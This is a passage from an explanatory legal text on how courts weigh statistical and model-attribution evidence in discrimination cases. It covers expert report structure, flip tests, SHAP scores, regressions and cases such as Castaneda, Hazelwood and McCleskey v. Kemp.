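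A weakness that might get a score excluded in an American court therefore tends to reduce its weight in these courts. The parties have their main opportunity to influence the expert's analysis earlier, when the court decides what to ask. The question "Did the model discriminate?" leaves every choice of method to the expert, so a claimant should propose a narrower one, such as whether the model would have approved her application if the entry for sex alone had been different.

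### A model outline for the expert's report

In an American federal case, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a retained expert to disclose a full statement of opinions, the reasons for them and the data the expert considered. A court can exclude opinions that the expert holds back. For an attribution analysis, a report could follow this order:

1. The questions counsel asked, and a short answer to each. For example: "In the version of the model that scored this application, changing the group entry from member to non-member lowers the total from 55 to 45. The lender refused applications at 50 or above."
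2. The expert's qualifications, including work on the same type of model, with the fees and past testimony that Rule 26 requires.
3. The model file, inputs, preprocessing code and threshold, how the expert confirmed that the lender used them for this decision, and anything the lender refused to produce.
4. The output, baselines, treatment of correlated inputs and grouping of features, with the reason for each choice and for any departure from the written plan.
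5. The attribution scores for members and non-members, with ranges from repeated runs.
6. The flip test, or tests of suspected proxies if the model has no protected attribute among its inputs.
7. Error rates from models with known penalties, and what size of penalty the procedure can detect.
8. Other explanations for the result, including any runs that favour the lender.
9. What the expert has no opinion on, such as anyone's purpose or the business need for an input.
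10. The code, software versions and random seeds, in a form that lets the other side's expert repeat the work.

The flip test, which changes one entry and runs the model again, deserves as much prominence as the SHAP scores. If the judge excludes SHAP, a claimant with a separate expert opinion based on the flip test still has admissible evidence of what the change did.

### The motion to exclude

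A defendant's best argument is usually that the evidence lacks fit. If the claim requires but-for causation and the report only divides the risk points among features, the lender can argue that the expert has not addressed the legal question. The claimant should reply with the threshold and the flip test. A claimant who has neither should offer the score only as evidence that the model used the attribute, which may still help under Title VII's motivating-factor standard.

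The lender may also object that the expert examined a different model, either a later version or a stand-in fitted to past decisions. The claimant can answer the objection about versions by matching the file's hash to the one in the lender's logs. The objection to a stand-in is much harder to answer, because a stand-in may rely on different inputs from the real model. If the lender refused to let anyone run the real model, the claimant can point out that the lender created the problem, but that argument belongs in a motion to compel access. A judge who finds the opinion unreliable can exclude it even if the lender's refusal is why the expert used a stand-in.

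The defendant will probably quote the impossibility theorems at length. The claimant can reply that the theorems don't cover a yes-or-no attribute such as group membership. Age isn't a yes-or-no attribute, so an expert giving an opinion on how a neural network uses age should base it on rerunning the model with different ages.

The defendant can also argue that the expert tried many settings and kept the most damaging one. The claimant can answer this almost fully with a dated plan and a report of every baseline. Without them, the claimant can still argue that the choice of setting affects only the weight of the evidence rather than its admissibility, but this argument is weak when a different reasonable setting would have given race a score of zero.

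If the expert estimated applicants' race, the lender will cite *Kaplan*. The plaintiff can reply that the expert used a published method and checked it on applicants who had reported their own race.

The lender can ask the judge to exclude the percentages under Rule 403 even if the rest of the report is admitted. The claimant should usually accept that exclusion, because the statement "the model would have approved her if the race entry had been different" is easier for a jury to understand than a Shapley share and closer to what the law requires her to prove.

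## How courts weigh statistical proof of discrimination

An expert report that survives a motion to exclude still has to persuade a judge or jury. American courts have little experience with attribution scores, but since the 1970s they have often had to decide whether statistics from jury lists, hiring records, salaries and sentences support a finding of discrimination.

### Ruling out chance

A grand jury in Hidalgo County, Texas, indicted Rodrigo Partida in 1972. He argued that the county had kept Mexican Americans like him off its grand juries. Mexican Americans made up 79.1 per cent of the county's population, but of the 870 people it had summoned over 11 years, only 339 (39 per cent) had Spanish surnames.

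In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the US Supreme Court compared these figures with a random draw from the population. Such a draw would produce about 870 × 0.791 = 688 Mexican Americans. The standard deviation, which measures how far chance usually moves the result, is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{np(1-p)}=\sqrt{870\times0.791\times0.209}\approx12$$

where $n$ is the number of people summoned and $p$ is the group's share of the population. The shortfall was 349 people, or about 29 standard deviations. The Court wrote that with samples this large, a gap of more than two or three would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random. The probability of a gap this large was less than 1 in 10<sup>140</sup>.

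A gap too large to be chance may still have an innocent explanation. The state's lawyer suggested that differences in schooling explained this one. The Court calculated that Mexican Americans still made up 65 per cent of adults with some schooling, which left a gap that chance could hardly explain. But it preferred not to rely on this figure, because no lower court had tested the assumptions behind it. It relied instead on the original gap and the selection method, in which commissioners chose names using their own judgement and could recognise a Spanish surname. This was enough for a prima facie case of intentional discrimination. The state then had to rebut that case, but it had called none of the commissioners to testify.

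Justice Powell, dissenting, agreed that chance had not produced the gap but thought neutral causes were more likely than an intent to discriminate. Three of the five commissioners in Partida's case were Mexican American.

The number of standard deviations also depends on sample size. Suppose a lender refuses 20.3 per cent of 500,000 group members and 20.0 per cent of 500,000 other applicants. The gap is about 3.7 standard deviations but affects only 3 members in 1,000. The opposite problem arose in the Fourth Circuit's *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), where one year of jury data was too small a sample to support even a marginal inference of discrimination.

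*Representative Cross Section* (2026), a law journal note on jury pools, recommends that courts use absolute disparity, comparative disparity and the number of standard deviations together. In Hidalgo County, Mexican Americans were 79 per cent of the population but only 39 per cent of the people summoned. The absolute disparity was therefore 40 percentage points, and the comparative disparity was 51 per cent (40 divided by 79). The note focuses mainly on small minorities, whose exclusion the absolute disparity can understate. If a county leaves a group that makes up 4 per cent of its population off its jury lists entirely, the absolute disparity is only 4 points.

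### Choosing the comparison population

The result of such a test also depends on which population the expert uses for comparison. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the government accused a suburban school district near St. Louis of refusing to hire Black teachers. Of the 405 teachers the district hired over two years, 15 were Black. The government compared this with the share of Black teachers in the city and the surrounding county, which was 15.4 per cent. The district wanted to leave out the city, whose own schools were trying to keep their teaching staff half Black. Without the city, the figure was 5.7 per cent.

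| Comparison area | Black teachers expected | Black teachers hired | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and county | 62 | 15 | More than 6 |
| County only | 23 | 15 | Less than 2 |

The Supreme Court did not choose between them. It sent the case back so that the trial judge could find out, among other things, how far the city's policy had drawn away teachers who might have applied to Hazelwood. It also said that reliable records of who had applied would be very relevant.

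A lender or employer that screens applications with a model usually has records of the people it screened, so its expert can avoid much of the *Hazelwood* dispute. But those records leave out anyone the company discouraged from applying, and they can mislead if the expert combines decisions the company made separately. Borhani (2025), in *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial*, warns that improper aggregation can create an apparent disparity.

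Suppose a screening tool passes 60 per cent of applicants for one job and 10 per cent for another, at the same rates for men and women. If 80 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women apply for the first job, and the rest apply for the second, the tool passes 50 per cent of men overall and 20 per cent of women. An expert should therefore compare applicants for the same job before attributing that gap to the tool.

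### Regressions and the factors they leave out

A regression tries to make such comparisons for many factors at once. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) gives the example of a pay lawsuit in which an expert estimates how much of the difference between men's and women's salaries remains after accounting for education and experience. A simple version is

$$y_i=\alpha+\beta g_i+\gamma x_i+\varepsilon_i$$

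Here $y_i$ is the pay of employee $i$, $g_i$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and $x_i$ is the set of factors the expert controls for. The coefficient $\beta$ is the difference in pay between women and men that remains after those controls, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of pay the regression doesn't explain.

In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), Black employees of North Carolina's agricultural extension service used a regression to show that in 1974 they earned on average $331 a year less than white employees with the same job title, education and length of service. The employer objected that the regression ignored differences in pay between counties. The Supreme Court answered that an analysis covering "the major factors" can still count as evidence (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *US Supreme Court Again Strikes Down a Regression Model*). In *Sobel v. Yeshiva Univ* (1988), the Second Circuit read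 this to mean that a defendant must show that the missing factors would have reduced the disparity.

Defendants can often calculate how much of a pay gap an omitted factor explains. Suppose women at a company earn $4,000 less than men with the same job title and education, but also have three fewer years of experience on average. If each year of experience adds $500 to pay, experience explains $1,500 of the gap and leaves $2,500. An employer that only points out that the analysis omitted experience has not shown how much of the gap experience explains.

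A regression can also fail as evidence because it misrepresents how the employer made decisions. The EEOC relied on regressions when it accused the retailer Sears of discriminating against women in hiring. According to the National Academies' manual, the appeals court accepted regression as a common way to prove disparate treatment, but upheld a finding that the EEOC's regressions had no persuasive value because they did not accurately reflect Sears's complex hiring decisions.

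More controls do not always make a regression better. At the 2018 trial in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, two economists studied the same six years of admissions records. Peter Arcidiacono, for the claimants, found that Harvard penalised Asian American applicants, but David Card, for Harvard, found no statistically significant effect. Arcidiacono left out recruited athletes, children of alumni and some other favoured applicants, while Card included them. Card also analysed each year separately and controlled for parents' occupations.

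The most important disagreement was over the personal rating, a score that admissions officers gave for qualities such as courage and kindness. Asian American applicants received lower personal ratings on average than white applicants. Arcidiacono left the rating out of his preferred model because he thought race had influenced it. Card included it because Harvard used it to make decisions.

Suppose Asian American applicants receive ratings 2 points lower than those of white applicants with the same records, and each point raises the chance of admission by 3 percentage points. A regression that omits the rating shows a racial gap of 6 percentage points, while one that controls for it shows none. The first result is closer to the truth if prejudice lowered the ratings, and the second is closer if the ratings reflect real differences in essays and references, but neither regression can show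 why the ratings differ.

Judge Allison Burroughs preferred to include the rating, although she acknowledged that leaving it out produced a small but statistically significant penalty. She also gave weight to other evidence, including the admissions officers' testimony and the claimants' failure to present any individual applicant whom Harvard had treated this way. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard's use of race on other grounds, without settling the statistical dispute.

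An attribution analysis has the same weakness when people supply some of the model's inputs. If a model uses a personal rating but not race, interventional SHAP will attribute the whole difference to the rating and none of it to race. The expert then has to investigate how people produced the ratings, because nothing in the model shows whether the ratings were fair.

### McCleskey v. Kemp

The Supreme Court took its strictest view of statistics in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). A Georgia jury had convicted Warren McCleskey, a Black man, of murdering a white police officer during a robbery, and had recommended the death penalty. He challenged the sentence using a study by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. The study found these rates of death sentences:

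| | White victim | Black victim |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant | 22% | 1% |
| White defendant | 8% | 3% |

Cases with white victims might have been more serious in other ways, so the researchers collected data on 230 non-racial factors. After controlling for 39 of them, one model estimated odds ratios of 4.3 for having a white victim and 1.1 for being a Black defendant. The Court described people accused of killing white victims as "4.3 times as likely" to receive a death sentence, but 4.3 was a ratio of odds, not probabilities.

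In the researchers' larger model, McCleskey's case fell in a middle range of seriousness, where juries had a real choice. In that range, the death-sentence rate was 34.4 per cent when the victim was white and 14.4 per cent when the victim was Black. The first rate is 2.4 times the second, but the odds are 3.1 times as high, so anyone who mistakes the odds ratio for a ratio of rates will overstate the disparity. An expert who explains a credit model in log-odds can mislead a jury in the same way.

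The trial judge found the study unreliable. Some records were incomplete, and adding 20 variables to the 230 made the effect of race much less statistically significant. He also objected that the largest model failed to predict the outcome "in half of the cases". He had misread the statistic, which measured how much of the variation in sentences the model accounted for (nearly half), not how many cases it predicted correctly.

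The Supreme Court assumed that the study was statistically valid and still ruled 5–4 against McCleskey. To prove an equal protection violation, he had to show that the decision-makers in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose, and he had no evidence specific to that case. His own expert had testified that the models described average effects and not "the experience of a single individual".

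The Court had accepted statistics as proof of discriminatory purpose in cases about jury lists and employment, so it had to explain why this case was different. Hundreds of juries, each with different members, had made the decisions in the study. They could consider anything relevant about the defendant and the crime, while an employer judges applicants against largely the same qualifications. An employer can also explain a disparity, but courts do not let jurors testify about what motivated their verdicts. The Court also demanded "exceptionally clear proof" before it would infer that anyone had abused the discretion on which criminal justice depends.

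McCleskey also argued that Georgia itself had acted with a discriminatory purpose by keeping the death penalty despite these results. Under *Feeney*, the veterans' preference case, he had to show that legislators kept the law because of its racial effect, and the Court found that he had not.

Justice Brennan's dissent restated the estimate in terms of individual defendants. In cases like McCleskey's, 20 of every 34 defendants sentenced to death for killing a white person would have been spared if the victim had been Black, so race more likely than not determined the sentence. Brennan argued that this risk was enough to violate the ban on cruel and unusual punishment, which in his view required no proof of intent. The Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp* reports that a 2019 study followed the same cases to their conclusion and found that Baldus had understated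 the disparity.

### When one model makes every decision

Much of the reasoning in *McCleskey* depends on the fact that hundreds of separate juries made the decisions. By contrast, the Court said that an employer's decisions over time are fairly attributable to the employer, so an unexplained disparity can indicate a consistent policy. This reasoning applies even more strongly to a lender that runs every application through one fixed model. The model's inputs are known, and the lender's developers can testify about why they chose them.

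The problem of applying an average to an individual also becomes much smaller. Nobody could tell which 20 of Brennan's 34 defendants would have lived. The appeals court had observed that no two capital crimes are exact duplicates, but an expert with a model can run a flip test by duplicating a record and changing only the race entry. If a lender's model takes race as an input and has refused 34 Black applicants, the expert can test all 34 records and identify each person the model would have approved with a different race entry.

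But *McCleskey* also required proof of purpose, and a fixed model helps a claimant much less with that. If race is an input, a claimant under the discrimination statutes can rely on *Manhart*, the pension case. If the model uses only postcodes, a consistent racial effect still doesn't show why the lender chose postcodes. A lender that keeps such a model after learning of the effect is in much the same position as Georgia's legislature, which the Court did not hold responsible.

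The comparison with a single decision-maker also fails if the lender changes its model every month or lets employees overrule it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the hiring software case, each employer could also apply its own settings. An expert needs to show that one version of one model made the decisions before treating them as a single policy.

### Four measures of one lender's decisions

Experts may present a gap in outcomes, a regression coefficient, an attribution score and a flip test as if they all measured the same thing.

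| Evidence | What it estimates | Uncertainty | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome disparity | The difference between groups' refusal rates | Sampling error, and doubt about the comparison population | The practice disadvantages the group |
| Regression coefficient | The difference that remains in past decisions after controlling for recorded factors | A standard error, and doubt about the choice of controls | People with the same recorded facts fared differently |
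| Attribution score | One input's share of the model's output, relative to a baseline | Variation between runs, and between reasonable settings | The model used the input, if the method is interventional |
| Flip test | Whether changing one entry changes one person's decision | None from sampling if the model is fixed, but possible doubt about the version or record | The entry was a but-for cause of the model's decision |

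The original scorecard adds 50 points for high debt, 45 for a missed payment and 10 for group membership, and the lender refuses anyone with 50 or more. Suppose equal numbers of members and non-members apply, and 40 per cent of members and 20 per cent of non-members have high debt. In both groups, 30 per cent have missed a payment, whether or not they have high debt.

The lender refuses 20 per cent of non-members, all because they have high debt. It refuses 58 per cent of members, 40 per cent because they have high debt and another 18 per cent because they have a missed payment and the extra 10 points. The outcome disparity is therefore 38 percentage points. A linear regression of refusals that controls for debt and missed payments gives a coefficient of about 22 percentage points for membership. Every member has an attribution score of 10 risk points when compared with a non-member with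 the same finances. A flip test changes the decision for 18 of every 58 refused members.

These figures are all correct. The 38 points include the difference in debt, which the lender may be able to justify. The regression coefficient averages the effect of membership over people with different finances, including those with high debt, for whom membership makes no difference. The attribution score is the same for all 58 refused members, including the 40 whom the lender would have refused anyway. Only the flip test identifies the 18 who would have got the loan if they had not been members.

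The measures also have different kinds of uncertainty. If the lender's records cover 1,000 applicants from each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the outcome disparity is about 34 to 42 points. The 10-point figure has no sampling error, because the expert can calculate it exactly from the card. An expert who puts a confidence interval on an attribution score should explain what it covers. Usually it shows only how much the score varies when the software draws different samples, and doesn't account for a poorly chosen baseline.

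A regression on past decisions can detect discrimination that an attribution score misses, because the score describes only the model. Suppose a lender's model ignores race and refuses 20 per cent of both Black and white applicants with the same finances. Loan officers then approve half of the white applicants the model refused, but none of the Black applicants. The interventional score for race is 0, while a regression on the final decisions shows a gap of 10 percentage points in approval rates. The loan officers discriminated after the model had run, so no analysis of the model would find it.

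A regression can miss a recent change in the model. If a lender added a penalty for race in November, a regression on the whole year's decisions would dilute its effect with ten months of decisions made without it. An expert with access to the November model could find the full penalty immediately. The expert can also list every input the model uses, which avoids the omitted-factor problem in *Bazemore* as long as the question is only how the model works.

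### Kim and Eisler's case for algorithmic evidence

Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that disparate impact law works better against algorithms than against people, contrary to the common view that discrimination law can't keep up with automated decisions. They base their argument on three properties of algorithms.

First, an algorithm applies the same criteria every time, while a hiring manager may judge two identical résumés differently depending on mood or the time of day, which makes a pattern hard to detect. Chatbots' answers involve some randomness, but Kim and Eisler cite a study in which several language models produced stable racial and gender patterns when they scored about 361,000 résumés.

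An expert can also rerun an algorithm, a property called replicability. A claimant can therefore propose a less discriminatory alternative, such as removing one input, and measure the difference. An algorithm is a specific practice, whereas in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) the Supreme Court rejected a nationwide class action partly because thousands of managers had used their own discretion, leaving no common practice to challenge.

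Finally, they call algorithms flat, meaning that an algorithm is a single fixed process. A manager's decision may combine stated criteria with unconscious bias and workplace culture, and they call human judgement "the original black box". An algorithm may also be too complicated for anyone to understand, but a disparate impact claimant can compare its results for two groups without understanding it.

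Kim and Eisler acknowledge that few such lawsuits have succeeded, and mainly blame a lack of information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm screened them. Kim and Eisler recommend letting testers submit invented applications, requiring companies to report outcomes by group, and giving regulators the right to audit aggregate results.

The argument is convincing for a claimant who has the model and the applicants' records. The description of the statistical work as simply running the model and comparing groups is less convincing, because the expert still has to choose the right people to run through the model, as *Hazelwood* shows. The model's results can be perfectly consistent even when the comparison is badly chosen.

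The more serious objection is that this evidence helps disparate impact claims much more than claims of intent. Kim and Eisler limit their argument to disparate impact, and *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* explains that claimants usually rely on that theory because it is hard to ascribe intent to a model. Flatness makes intent even harder to prove, because a model with no competing motives to confuse the evidence also has no discriminatory motive to find. The claimant still has to investigate the people who built or used the model.

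Opacity also affects the two kinds of case differently. Kim and Eisler reason that a company will struggle to justify a model it can't explain. That is true in a disparate impact case, where the company has to prove business necessity. In an American disparate treatment case, the burden of persuasion stays with the claimant, so such a model may help the company.

Kim and Eisler partly answer the objection by pointing out that courts and sceptics often value disparate impact law as a way to expose hidden intent. A large, consistent gap with no business explanation could expose such intent. But training software on old records can produce the same kind of gap without anyone intending it. Consistency makes it easier to rule out chance, as in *Castaneda*, but it doesn't establish whether someone chose to discriminate or the software learned the pattern from the records.

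### Evidence that turns a score into proof of purpose

To prove discriminatory purpose, claimants need evidence that would be much more likely if someone wanted to disadvantage the group than if no one did. A high attribution score for a postcode often fails this test, because ordinary training software gives weight to any postcode that predicts loan default.

Bayes' rule shows how much other evidence can add:

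$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{evidence}\mid\text{purpose})}{\Pr(\text{evidence}\mid\text{no purpose})}$$

Suppose a judge initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a lender acted with a discriminatory purpose. A high attribution score for postcode would appear 90 per cent of the time if the lender had that purpose and 60 per cent of the time if it didn't, so the score raises the odds only to 1.5 to 9, or a 14 per cent chance. The claimant then produces documents proving that the lender's managers rejected an equally accurate model without postcodes and gave no reason. If that is eight times as likely with a discriminatory purpose as without one, the odds rise to 12 to 9, or a 57 per cent chance. The figures are invented and judges don't calculate this way, but the example shows why documents can be stronger evidence than a second statistical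 analysis.

Design documents are most useful when they explain choices that a developer must make, such as which inputs to offer the model, what it should predict and which past decisions it should learn from. A note saying that an input will "keep the neighbourhood mix the same" would be strong evidence if the input then received a high attribution score. The lender could argue that the idea had no effect if there were no score, or that the software found the pattern by itself if there were no note.

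Ignored warnings are harder to use, because *Feeney* requires more than knowledge of the harm. The claimant should therefore compare how the company responded to different warnings. Suppose analysts report that a hiring model wrongly rejects veterans, and the company fixes the problem within a week. They also report a similar problem for Black applicants that is equally cheap to fix, but the company does nothing for a year. That difference is evidence of discriminatory purpose, particularly if the same manager made both decisions.

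Evidence about individuals can also help prove discrimination. Besides statistics, the government's evidence in *Hazelwood* included the district's hiring history, its vague and subjective procedures, and the cases of 55 Black applicants it had rejected. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court said that workers' testimony had "brought the cold numbers convincingly to life". A flip test can help a claimant choose which rejected applicants to call as witnesses, because it identifies those whose results would have changed.

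Some newer models also write out reasons before they give an answer. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* notes that this has led some people to consider disparate treatment claims based on the "intent" in that text. The text is weak proof by itself, because researchers have found that it can leave out part of how the model reached its answer. It becomes much stronger if a manager reads that an applicant is "close to retirement", agrees, and rejects the applicant, because the claimant then has evidence of the manager's own reason.

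### When a defendant reports a score near zero

If race is not an input to the model, its interventional attribution score is automatically zero. A defendant may reply that the score for race is close to zero, but in this case the score gives the court no information beyond the list of inputs.

If race is an input, the judge should ask how large a penalty the analysis could have missed. Suppose the estimated score is 0.5 points, but repeated runs range from −3 to 4. The penalty could still be 3 points, so the result is weak evidence that there was none. Justice Stevens made a similar point in his dissent in *Hazelwood*. Even with the city excluded, there were 15 Black teachers when 23 were expected, and this shortfall did not prove the absence of discrimination just because it was too small to prove discrimination.

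A small score can also affect many people near the threshold. Suppose a lender adds only one point for race, and that point moves 2 per cent of 100,000 Black applicants to the refusal threshold. The lender refuses 2,000 people because of their race, although a chart of average scores would show almost no effect.

A near-zero attribution score for race deserves substantial weight when an independent expert has calculated it for the deployed model, against baselines that include the legal comparator, and has shown that the method detects small penalties planted as a test. The defendant should also run flip tests, which change only the race entry, on the claimant's record and a large sample of others. If no decision changes, and employees did not overrule the model, the claimant will find it very hard to prove that the race entry affected the result. A claimant who still alleges disparate treatment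 would then need evidence that someone chose another input because of race.
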